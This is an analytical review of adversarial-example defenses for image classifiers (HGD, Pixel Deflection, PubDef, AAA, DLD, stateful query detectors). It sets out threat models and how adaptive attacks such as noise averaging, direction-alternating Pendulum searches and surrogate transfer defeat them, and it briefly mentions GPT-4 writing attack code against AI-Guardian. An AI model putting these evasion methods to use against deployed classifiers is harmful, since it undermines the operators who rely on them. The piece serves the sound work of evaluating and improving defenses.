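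HGD could be useful in the same way if many people ran standard attacks on public classifiers and submitted the results. Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the 2019 guide and the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, suggests in the latter that the choice between models should depend partly on how often attackers turn up. If a defense costs $c$ points of accuracy on clean images and gains $g$ points on attacked ones, it raises overall accuracy when the share of attacked images, $p$, satisfies

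$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

HGD lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on clean images and raised it by 31.2 points on its paper's black-box set at 16/255. It would therefore improve overall accuracy once attackers had altered more than about 1.6% of the images. Even if half of those attackers knew about HGD and it did nothing to stop them, the threshold would rise only to 3.1%.

This is perhaps the best case for HGD, but it depends on attackers still using the methods of 2017. Against OPS, the strongest transfer attack in the 2026 benchmark, HGD did only 0.6 points better than an undefended network. A gain that small would raise the threshold to about 45%.

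Gilmer and colleagues describe this dependence as a question of who moves first. If attackers commit to a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues call this a reactive defense, while a proactive defense has to withstand whatever attackers try next. HGD was trained reactively, on 210,000 images from a fixed set of attacks. But operators of a reactive defense have to keep retraining it, as operators of spam filters do, and Liao and colleagues didn't present HGD as needing regular updates.

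Gilmer and colleagues also note that Carlini and Wagner showed that several detectors were poor proactive defenses but did not discuss whether the detectors had any merit as reactive ones. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules in each paper might have prevented some of this cycle of claims and refutations.

### Are secret weights like a cryptographic key?

Security engineers still follow a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) summarizes it as the requirement that a system remain secure even if everything about it except a key becomes public. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and consider it unreasonable to expect a defense's algorithm to stay secret, even in a black-box threat model.

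Kerckhoffs's principle therefore counts against any claim that relies on the attacker not knowing about the defense. It doesn't rule out a claim about an attacker who knows the method but lacks the weights, if the weights can serve as a key. Carlini and colleagues propose two tests for a secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract it. A defense that added the same random numbers to every output would fail the second test, because an attacker could find them by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

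The table compares an ordinary cryptographic key with the secrets available to the two defenses.

| | Cryptographic key | HGD's weights | Pixel Deflection's random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually 16 or 32 bytes | Millions of numbers | A few hundred random choices per image |
| Replacement after a leak | Almost instant | 20 to 30 training passes on six GPUs | Automatic on every run |
| What queries reveal | Nothing useful, if the cipher is sound | Enough to help train a substitute | Nothing lasting, since the next run uses new draws |
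| Use of a different key to an attacker | None | Probably considerable, judging by the break of MagNet | Considerable, since the same image fooled nearly every run |

HGD's weights compare badly with a key in every row. The last row matters most, because replacing a leaked denoiser helps little if the new one has the same weaknesses. Pixel Deflection's random draws pass both of Carlini and colleagues' tests, and the guide specifically accepts fresh randomness as a secret. But the draws gave no protection, because the attackers didn't need to know them. A defender can reasonably expect to keep a secret that passes the tests, but keeping it doesn't guarantee security.

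Some later designers added a key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, make the algorithm public and keep a key secret. They state in their abstract that they don't address the white-box case, so an attack that used the key wouldn't contradict their claims. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) also transforms the image with a key, but the key isn't easy to replace because the model must be retrained. *SpanKey* (2026), which is about controlling who may use a network, assumes that the weights may leak and keeps a separate matrix secret.

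Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, points out that an insider might leak a model's weights, or the owner of a device that runs the model might recover them from the software. Liao and colleagues gave identity authentication and autonomous driving as examples of applications at risk. If the classifier runs on a phone or in a car, every buyer has a copy of the weights and could try to extract them.

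Even so, secrecy can make attacks harder. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) compares a fully informed attacker with one who lacks the training data and the model's prior (its starting assumptions about the parameters). In a simple regression task, the two did about equally well with weak attacks, but the less informed attacker did much worse above a certain attack strength. Papernot thinks the gains from a secret design are usually quite limited, but also recommends comparing the resources needed to get around a defense with those the attacker has. By that standard, secrecy might be enough against an attacker with little to gain.

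### How realistic is an attacker with full knowledge?

Liao and colleagues put black-box defense first because they thought white-box attacks were less likely in practice. Later evidence about real attackers partly supports them. In the abstract of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues conclude that attackers use simple tactics and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritized adversarial defenses.

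In slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been around for decades.

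Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. From this and other evidence, the researchers argue that defenses that work only against attackers with limited knowledge have value, because such attackers are more common.

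*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders don't have access to these systems' gradients and usually can't query the systems. The paper concludes that most defenses against gradient attacks bring these systems little benefit relative to the defenses' drawbacks.

But this evidence also counts against the threat model in HGD's tests, because a transfer attacker also computes gradients, just on a different network. Someone who edits a phishing page by hand doesn't run FGSM on either Inception v4 or the defended system. If real attackers rarely use gradients, a defender has less reason to use a denoiser trained to remove perturbations made by gradient attacks, whether or not its weights are secret.

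The evidence is also incomplete, because an incident database contains only what people noticed and reported, and a successful adversarial example may look like an ordinary mistake. Near the end of the slides, Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

An attacker may also not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, measures their effect and keeps the best one. The search is otherwise much like the paper's gradient attack. The lack of gradient attacks in the wild therefore doesn't show that attackers can't exploit the same weaknesses in other ways.

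In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini (2021) also urged researchers to attack and defend real systems under realistic threat models. One example was a content filter that an attacker can query only a limited number of times, without knowing the network's architecture or the system's preprocessing. This attacker knows much less than the one in the 2018 note, but is still trying to beat a filter and can plan for some unknown preprocessing. Carlini's later position therefore supports testing against attackers with limited knowledge, but not against attackers who never consider that a defense might exist.

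White-box tests are also useful even without real attackers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker searching for it might find it. This is a good reason to run white-box tests, but finding a failure this way doesn't show that an outsider could find it.

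### Realistic attackers have more freedom

Gilmer and colleagues mainly object to the rule that an attacker may change an image only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes too small to see, but couldn't find a compelling one. Prakash and colleagues began their paper with two popular examples, banks that read checks by machine and cars that recognize stop signs. Gilmer and colleagues reply that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. Someone who alters a check so that only the machine misreads it will probably lose the money once a bank employee looks at the picture.

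Attackers with this freedom may not need to know much about the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time, which resisted large changes to every pixel. They drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the classifier still got it right. They needed a median of six tries and didn't use the weights, architecture or training data.

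HGD is hard to defend by appealing to realism. Real attackers may know less than Athalye and Carlini did, but they can also change the image by more than 16/255, the largest budget in HGD's tests. A defender who bases a threat model on real systems has to accept both differences.

The same criticism applies to the end-to-end attacks, which limited pixel changes to 2/255 or 4/255. Carlini and colleagues concede that such small changes don't match real threats well, but argue that a system that fails under this tight limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This is convincing when the attacker has the same knowledge in both cases, but it doesn't show what happens when an attacker can change the image more freely but has no access to the weights.

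### A middle position

Uesato and colleagues reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%, and they call much of the reported progress on white-box robustness illusory. But they still count HGD and ensemble adversarial training as progress against black-box attacks. They attribute this progress largely to standardized tests such as the NIPS 2017 competition.

These judgments are compatible because Uesato and colleagues have in mind a black-box attacker who has no access to the model and doesn't know which defense it uses. Athalye and Carlini allow a black-box attacker to know the defense. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what "black-box" means and partly about whether progress against attackers who don't know the defense is worth having. Uesato and colleagues value that progress more.

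Their position was the most accurate description of the evidence available in 2018. They credited HGD for its competition results without treating those results as evidence about informed attackers. But that credit applies only to the attacks of the time, because later transfer attacks, including some whose surrogates had no denoiser, removed most of HGD's advantage at 16/255.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) takes a similar approach to defenses that alter a language model's outputs to stop others from training a copy on them. It argues that a claim of robustness needs an explicit threat model, and that testers must use every capability the threat model allows the attacker. HGD's tests did not meet the second requirement even for a black-box threat model, because a black-box attacker could also have used momentum, more surrogates or a private copy of the defense.

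Another recent practice is to report white-box and black-box results separately. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) does this for a method that protects image hashes, the short codes that services use to recognize known pictures. At the largest of three budgets, attackers with full knowledge evaded the protected hashes 30.8% of the time on average. Black-box attackers never succeeded at the two smaller budgets, and their 1.3% average across all three implies about 4% at the largest. Reporting both results shows that the method is much weaker against attackers with full knowledge, without implying that the black-box figure is wrong.

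### What a white-box break proves

An attacker with full knowledge can always ignore some of it and copy what a less informed attacker would do. Let $R_{\text{full}}$ be the robust accuracy against the best possible attack by someone with full knowledge, and $R_k$ the robust accuracy against the best attack by some other attacker $k$. At the same budget,

$$R_{\text{full}} \le R_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

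If $R_{\text{full}}$ is 47%, the system will keep at least 47% accuracy against every attacker. If a white-box break reduces it to 0%, the only remaining guarantee is that $R_k$ is at least zero, which is true of any accuracy, so the black-box accuracy has to be measured. This is why Carlini and colleagues write that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness but not the reverse.

A white-box break rules out the possibility that a defense scored well against black-box attacks because most images had no adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. The claim that other attackers will also fail therefore needs separate evidence.

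The table applies this reasoning to a break that reduces accuracy to 0% within the budget stated in the claim.

| Claim | Effect of the break | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples exist within ε | Refuted | The attack produced some |
| The defense holds against attackers with full knowledge | Refuted | Such an attacker succeeded |
| It holds against aware attackers with queries | Seriously weakened | Answers from the system can guide a search for the same weaknesses, though the cost may be high |
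| It holds against aware attackers without queries | Weakened | They can break a private copy, but the images may not transfer |
| It holds against unaware attackers | Left standing | They search a different function and may never find these images |

In the fourth row, how much a white-box break counts depends heavily on the defense. For Pixel Deflection with a public classifier, the break comes close to refuting the claim, because an attacker who knows about the defense can run the whole system locally. For an HGD denoiser with private weights, the effect depends on how well attacks built on a copy transfer to the original.

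The claim "left standing" in the last row may still be false. Better transfer attacks can refute it without any knowledge of the defense, and at 16/255 they have refuted the stronger versions of HGD's claim.

### What the two papers claimed

Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack should stay within the threat model stated by a defense's authors. An attack outside that model can still be important research, but it isn't a break, because the authors never claimed to stop it. Under this rule, whether HGD was broken depends on whether its threat model is the one in the footnote or the abstract.

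| Statement | Attacker it covers | Effect of the white-box break |
|---|---|---|
| HGD resists "white-box" attacks better than ensemble adversarial training does (read with the footnote) | Has the classifier's weights but is unaware of the denoiser | Left standing for the attacks tested |
| The same statement in the usual sense of "white-box" | Has full knowledge | Refuted, since no system can do worse than 0% |
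| HGD is very robust against black-box attacks | Lacks the target's weights; awareness not specified | Weakened if the attacker is aware, otherwise left standing |
| Pixel Deflection restores most labels in its authors' tests | Has the classifier's weights but is unaware of the defense | Left standing |
| Pixel Deflection's lack of a derivative helps against attackers who differentiate through defenses | Has full knowledge | Refuted |
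| Pixel Deflection is effective against state-of-the-art attacks | Not specified | Refuted if these include attacks adapted to the defense |

The abstract should count for more than the footnote, because a qualification that reverses the usual meaning of a word needs to appear wherever Liao and colleagues use that word to state their main result. If they had claimed robustness only against oblivious and simple transfer attacks, the end-to-end break would have been new information about HGD but would not have refuted their claim.

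HGD's results also suggest that the "white-box" set was not a harder test. At 16/255, the version trained with class labels scored 73.2% on that set and 71.1% on the black-box set. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, since a stronger attacker should do at least as much damage as a weaker one. The "white-box" images came from attacks used in the denoiser's training, while the black-box images came from a network that wasn't used in training.

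Pixel Deflection's claims are harder to excuse. Prakash and colleagues defined "white-box" as access to the classifier's weights alone, but their argument from non-differentiability is about attackers who also know the transformation. Although BPDA became public only after the first version of their paper, they could have tested whether a gradient-free attack or a rough substitute for the gradient would work.

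Athalye and Carlini were therefore fair to call both methods "white-box defenses" in their title. Both papers had said they dealt with white-box attacks, and Athalye and Carlini note that many authors use "white-box" for attackers who are unaware of the defense. The label fits Pixel Deflection better, because that paper had itself raised the case of an attacker who knows about the defense.

Neither team had tested its defense against an attacker with full knowledge, but someone who reads only the title could still think that both had and that they got the wrong answer. Athalye and Carlini state in their introduction that the defenses fail "in the white-box threat model", but they leave out that condition in the conclusion, where they write only that the defenses aren't robust to adversarial examples.

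## Have later defenses kept a promise of black-box robustness only?

Several later defenses were presented with an explicit statement of which attackers they were meant to stop, so a white-box break wouldn't refute their claims. PubDef, which is meant to stop transfer attacks, appears to have no published break. Defenses against query attacks have done worse, as attackers who kept to the stated rules got past defenses that add random noise or alter scores, usually by making more queries.

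### PubDef and attacks from public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, argue that white-box attackers are unrealistic and that companies can already hinder other attackers by keeping weights secret, limiting queries and watching for suspicious ones. These measures don't stop someone who downloads a public model for the same task, attacks it and submits the resulting images to the company's classifier. PubDef trains a classifier to withstand this attack. Its threat model lets the attacker use any public model but rules out training a new one or running a query attack.

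The classifier learns from clean images and from adversarial examples that the defender makes by running PGD on a few public models. If $x'_i$ is the example made on public model $i$, training minimizes

$$\ell(m(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, \ell(m(x'_i), y),$$

where the weights $\pi_i$ set how much each public model counts. As with HGD, the models used to make the examples stay fixed, so the defender can make all the examples in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the data take about half as long as ordinary adversarial training.

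The choice of public models matters a great deal. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted them into four groups by training: normal, against limited changes to each pixel, against changes of limited Euclidean size, and against corruptions such as blur. For CIFAR-10, they took one model from each group.

They then ran 11 attack methods on each of 24 public models and scored the defense on the most damaging of the 264 combinations. At most four of these combinations had appeared in training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, including accuracy against the query attack Square.

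| Test | No defense | Best adversarially trained network | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% |
| Worst of 264 transfer attacks | 0.0% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| Square, 100 queries | 36.6% | 77.9% | 55.2% |
| Square, 1,000 queries | 0.2% | 67.3% | 8.8% |

On ImageNet, PubDef scored 63.0% against the worst transfer attack, compared with 36.2% for the adversarially trained network, and lost less than two points on clean images.

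This was a much harder test than HGD's, because most of the attacks were new to the classifier and the score was its accuracy under the most damaging attack instead of an average. In the same paper, Sitawarin and colleagues report that white-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, and they advise against using the defense where attackers could obtain the weights. Repeating that attack would therefore reveal nothing new about the claim.

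PubDef's own results suggest that an attacker might start with a kind of public model that the defense wasn't trained against. When Sitawarin and colleagues left the corruption-trained model out of training, accuracy against the worst attack fell from 88.6% to 56.9%, and that attack came from the missing group. The release of a new kind of public model could have a similar effect on a deployed PubDef classifier until the defender retrained it.

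Attackers could also train their own surrogate, and Sitawarin and colleagues concede that someone with enough money and determination might get past the defense this way. An attacker may not need to train anything if someone has published a PubDef classifier for the same task, because the threat model allows attackers to use public models. None of the 24 models in the test was a PubDef classifier, so the 88.6% doesn't cover this case.

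The 11 attack methods didn't include MEF or OPS, the two that nearly erased HGD's advantage in the 2026 benchmark. Attacking four public models at once left accuracy at 91.7%, higher than the best single-model attack did. Sitawarin and colleagues left more elaborate combinations to later work. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) has since proposed a method for attacking through many surrogates, which would be a natural next test.

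### Adding noise to every query

PubDef's weakness against queries seems easy to reduce. When Sitawarin and colleagues added random noise to each submitted image, accuracy after 1,000 queries rose from 8.8% to 79.8%, though accuracy on clean images fell to 88.9%. The method comes from *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021).

With fresh noise in each query, a query attacker's estimate of the gradient becomes

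$$\hat g = \frac{\ell(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - \ell(x + \nu v_2)}{\mu}\, u.$$

Here $u$ is the random direction the attacker tries and $\mu$ is the size of the step. The defender's noise is $v_1$ in one query and $v_2$ in the other, and $\nu$ sets its size. If $\nu$ is much larger than $\mu$, the difference between the two answers comes mostly from the noise. Qin and colleagues therefore argue that the ratio $\nu/\mu$ determines how well the defense works.

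An attacker can change this ratio by taking larger steps, but then gets a cruder estimate of the slope. A defender can change it by adding more noise, but the classifier then misclassifies more clean images. With $\nu = 0.02$ (pixel values run from 0 to 1), a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 74.9% to 73.0%.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reports that even slight noise can neutralize most query attacks. Qin and colleagues reply that this overlooks the attacker's ability to take larger steps. When the noise and the step were both 0.01, NES, an attack that estimates gradients much as SPSA does, almost always succeeded.

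Averaging repeated answers also reduces the noise. Suppose a change lowers the loss by 0.1, and the noise gives each answer a standard deviation of 0.3. About 41% of the time, an attacker who compares one answer from before the change with one from after it will misjudge whether the change helped. Averaging 10 answers for each side of the comparison lowers the error rate to 23%, and averaging 100 lowers it to 1%.

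Qin and colleagues themselves tested averaging, with 10,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of about 13/255. Averaging ten answers cut the Square attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. Each further increase in the number of answers helped less, so they concluded that averaging has a limited effect. But with ten answers the attack already succeeded on 88% of CIFAR-10 images and 83% of ImageNet images, which left little room for improvement.

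Averaging doesn't help every attack. On ImageNet, NES failed slightly more often with averaging (78.1%) than without it (76.2%), presumably because it used queries on repeats instead of new steps. Someone who had tested only NES could have concluded that averaging doesn't weaken the noise defense.

Later results agree with the ones for Square. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) raised Square's success rate against input noise from 56.8% to 82.7% by averaging ten answers at each step. They also tested a variant that adds the noise inside the network instead of to the image, from *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023). The success rate against that variant rose from 58.9% to 71.6%.

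The noise does make attacks take more queries, so a defender who promised only that would have kept the promise. Successful attacks on the input-noise defense took a mean of 48 queries without averaging and 1,829 with it.

### Reporting misleading scores

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) changes the scores that the system returns, without altering the image or the classifier. Its method, AAA, aims to give ordinary users a correct label and a sensible confidence while misleading anyone who uses the scores to search for an adversarial example.

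Such an attacker watches the margin, the top class's score minus the runner-up's, and tries to push it below zero. AAA divides the range of margins into intervals and reverses the slope within each one. With intervals of length 6, the system reports a true margin $L$ between 0 and 6 as $6 - L$. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2 and abandons that direction.

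AAA worked very well against ordinary query attacks. After 2,500 queries by Square at 8/255, a CIFAR-10 classifier with AAA still had 80.6% accuracy, compared with 0.1% without it and 67.4% for an adversarially trained network. AAA also made the reported confidence more accurate on clean images.

Chen and colleagues state that AAA isn't designed to stop white-box attacks, transfer attacks or query attacks that use only the label. It can't stop them because it never changes the classifier's label, so every adversarial example for the bare classifier also fools the defended one. The true robust accuracy stays the same. Any improvement in a test is what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity, because AAA can only make adversarial examples harder to find for attacks that follow the scores.

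An attacker who knows about the reversal can try to raise the margin. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy after 100 queries from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore designed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the reported margin rises and falls in a wave. Its accuracy stayed above 76% whether the attacker searched in the opposite direction or in both. They added that real attackers would need queries and effort to work out what the defender was doing.

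In 2026, two groups published almost the same attack on AAA-sine. The attacker alternates between lowering the margin until progress stops and raising it until progress stops again. Dashtbani and colleagues call this the Pendulum attack. It raised Square's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, although the average successful attack took 2,946 queries instead of 115.

In *Dashed Line Defense*, the other group, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), tried four tactics on several defenses. The table shows the accuracy of RegNet-Y, one of their ImageNet networks, after up to 2,500 queries at about 13/255. The last column is their own defense, DLD.

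| Attacker's tactic | No defense | Input noise | AAA, first version | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Square | 3.1% | 53.8% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Alternating direction | 6.9% | 58.2% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Accepting some worse images | 32.4% | 56.3% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Accepting fewer of them over time | 61.5% | 58.4% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

The first version of AAA has the best score in the top row and by far the worst of any defense in the second. The table also weakens the argument that attackers would have to discover the defense first. On this network, an attacker who alternates directions when there is no defense loses less than four points, and so could do it routinely. (On the most robust of the three networks tested, the cost was 24 points.)

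The input-noise column flatters that defense, because none of the four tactics includes averaging.

### Newer ways to alter the scores

DLD breaks the reported margin into short pieces. A better image gets a lower reported margin in some pieces and a higher one in the others. Suppose the intervals again have length 6. With Fu and colleagues' settings, the system reports a true margin $L$ between 0 and 6 as either $1.8 + 0.7L$ or $1.8 - 0.3L$, depending on the piece.

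An attacker at a true margin of 5 might see 5.3, then find an image with a true margin of 4 and see 0.6, which looks like a large improvement. An image with a true margin of 3 would then appear as 0.9 or 3.9. Both look worse than 0.6, so the attacker rejects the image and gets stuck. Reversing direction leads to similar traps.

Fu and colleagues prove that, against a randomized version of DLD, an ordinary attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps needed to cross an interval. The proof assumes that each step changes the scores only slightly and that the image starts at least one interval away from an error. These conditions can't have held for every image, since the ordinary Square attack still succeeded on 23.6% of them.

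DLD's reported worst case is 66.3%, its lowest accuracy over the four tactics. Reporting the lowest figure is good practice, but the tactic that produced it is a poor attack. It left the same network with 61.5% accuracy when there was no defense, so DLD added less than five points against it. A better test would be a tactic that could escape DLD's traps and still defeat an undefended network.

Dashtbani and colleagues also propose a defense that multiplies the classifier's raw scores by a random positive number for each query, which preserves their order. Averaging ten answers raised Square's success rate against it from 40.5% to 55.5%, a smaller gain than against input noise. They concede that an attacker could cancel out the randomness with enough repeated queries.

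But averaging may not be the best attack on this defense. In the paper's threat model, the attacker sees the multiplied scores. If the true scores are 5, 3 and 1, the top class leads the second by 2 and the third by 4. Multiplying all the scores by the same number changes both gaps but not their ratio, which stays at 0.5. An attacker who measured progress by this ratio would see no randomness.

The most recent proposal is GCD, from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026). It uses the classifier's own gradients to choose scores that point the attacker in a misleading direction. In trials on ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction implied by GCD's reported scores differed from the true direction by about 25 to 28 degrees on average, while the angle for AAA soon settled at 8 to 10 degrees.

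These angles leave the attacker a good deal of information. By Demontis and colleagues' formula, a small step 28 degrees off the best direction still gives 88% of the full increase in loss. On ImageNet, many of the angles were near 50 degrees, which would leave 64%. An attacker with enough queries could probably still make progress.

Javeri and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks on an ImageNet network. With GCD in place, averaging fooled the network on 24.0% of images and the Pendulum attack on 30.1%. But the ordinary Square attack had fooled the same network with GCD on 33.8% of images in their main experiment, so neither adaptive attack was well suited to GCD. The main experiment also allowed only 1,000 queries, about a third of the average number that successful Pendulum attacks needed against AAA-sine.

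The theory behind some of these defenses also has a gap. Qin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far an attacker remains from a solution after a given number of queries, and show that noise raises this limit. Fu and colleagues point out that a defender needs a lower limit. Raising the upper limit only means the attacker might do worse. One of Javeri and colleagues' two main theorems has the same form, but the other gives a lower limit on how often the attacker misjudges a single step.

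A defender could also return only the label, which would hide the scores from attackers without making label-only attacks any easier. The case for AAA and its successors therefore depends on how much users need confidence scores. GCD changes those scores more than any other method Javeri and colleagues compared. It shifts the returned probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, about twice as much as AAA.

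### Detecting similar queries

A query attack usually sends many nearly identical images, so a defender can look for that pattern. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Carlini, Wagner and Steven Chen proposed a system that records recent queries and raises an alarm when new ones are too similar to them.

They called for more research on black-box defenses because defenses against white-box attacks had "proven elusive". So although both had helped to break many defenses, they clearly didn't regard a black-box claim as worthless. Because a query detector can't stop an attacker who works on a surrogate model, they combined theirs with existing defenses against transfer attacks.

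*Blacklight* (2020) made the comparison practical at scale by using compact fingerprints of the queries. It often detected an attack after a handful of queries, when the attack would have needed several thousand to succeed. *Blacklight* also tested the defense against hypothetical attackers who learn the exact gradient from every query. This is an unusually demanding test for a defense against query attacks, since no real query attacker gets such good information. The defense detected all of the attacks that imitated C&W and 81% of those that imitated PGD.

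An attacker can respond by finding out how similar two queries can be before the system flags them, then keeping queries slightly further apart. Qin and colleagues mention that an attacker could also leave long gaps between queries, so that the defender has to store and search a much longer history. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng and colleagues developed adaptive attacks on detectors of this kind and concluded that such defenses are not yet secure against black-box attackers.

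Making the detector stricter isn't enough to solve this, because it may also flag legitimate users, such as someone who uploads several frames from the same video. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) gives upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch at a given false-alarm rate.

Detection could still be useful alongside noise. To average out the noise, an attacker has to send the same image repeatedly, and repeats are the easiest queries to detect. The attacker would have to average over images that differ enough to escape detection, and would learn less from each one.

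### AI-Guardian and the wider record

AI-Guardian, a 2023 defense published at a leading security conference, relies on a secret held by the defender. Carlini (2023) broke it in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, finding it no more robust than an undefended classifier. Carlini wrote none of the attack code but instructed GPT-4 to write it, which was sometimes faster. Agents now attack published defenses with much less guidance.

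Carlini also reports that the original evaluation contained warning signs that the defense would fail. If a defender replies that real attackers would not have the secret, the secret has to pass the same tests as HGD's weights.

A survey of many defenses helps show whether these individual cases are typical. In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defenses on two image datasets, using six attacks. Against an adaptive black-box attacker, seven of the nine defenses on each dataset improved accuracy by less than 25%. These results suggest that most defenses of the period offered only modest protection even against black-box attacks, though a few did better.

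### What a fair test includes

The claims above cover different attackers. Sitawarin and colleagues exclude query attacks and privately trained surrogates, Qin and colleagues exclude transfer attacks, and Chen and colleagues exclude both transfer and label-only attacks. Suya's complaint about inconsistent assumptions in papers on black-box attacks therefore also applies to defenses. A company that deploys one of these systems may face all of these attackers, including one who starts with a transferred image and improves it with queries. A test of several defenses used together has to let the attacker combine methods.

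A test of a transfer claim should include surrogates that contain the defense. For PubDef, this would mean crafting attacks on a private copy trained the same way on separate data. Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet using private copies, which shows why a good score on undefended surrogates isn't enough. If the threat model excludes such copies, as PubDef's does, the result is still worth reporting because it shows how much the claim depends on that exclusion.

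Query attacks should also adapt to the defense. Fu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, which found that white-box evaluations without adaptive attacks had made defenses look more robust than they were, and they see the same problem in black-box tests. Some of the attacks described as adaptive in the recent papers were weak, and two simple comparisons would have shown this. An adaptive attack should still work well on an undefended network, and it should damage the defended one at least as much as the ordinary attack does.

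The tests described here allowed from 100 to 10,000 queries per image, and several defenses looked good mainly at the lower end of that range. A plot of accuracy against the number of queries would let readers judge a defense by how many queries an attacker could make, and would show whether the test stopped too early, while accuracy was still falling.

The score should count the worst attack on each image, as the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends. Javeri and colleagues instead report the larger of two overall success rates, 30.1% for Pendulum and 24.0% for averaging. If the two attacks fooled different images, an attacker who tried both would succeed on 54.2% of images. The ordinary Square attack should count as well, which raises the minimum combined success rate to 33.8%.

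Finally, a white-box result should appear beside the black-box one, even when the claim doesn't cover white-box attacks. The white-box result has to come from an attack that gets past any misleading scores. Chen and colleagues warn that AAA would raise a classifier's accuracy under the standard AutoAttack test without making it more robust, so the white-box result for AAA should be the accuracy of the underlying classifier. The gap between the white-box and black-box results measures how much protection depends on limiting what attackers know and can do. For PubDef on CIFAR-10, all of the 88.6% accuracy depends on those limits.
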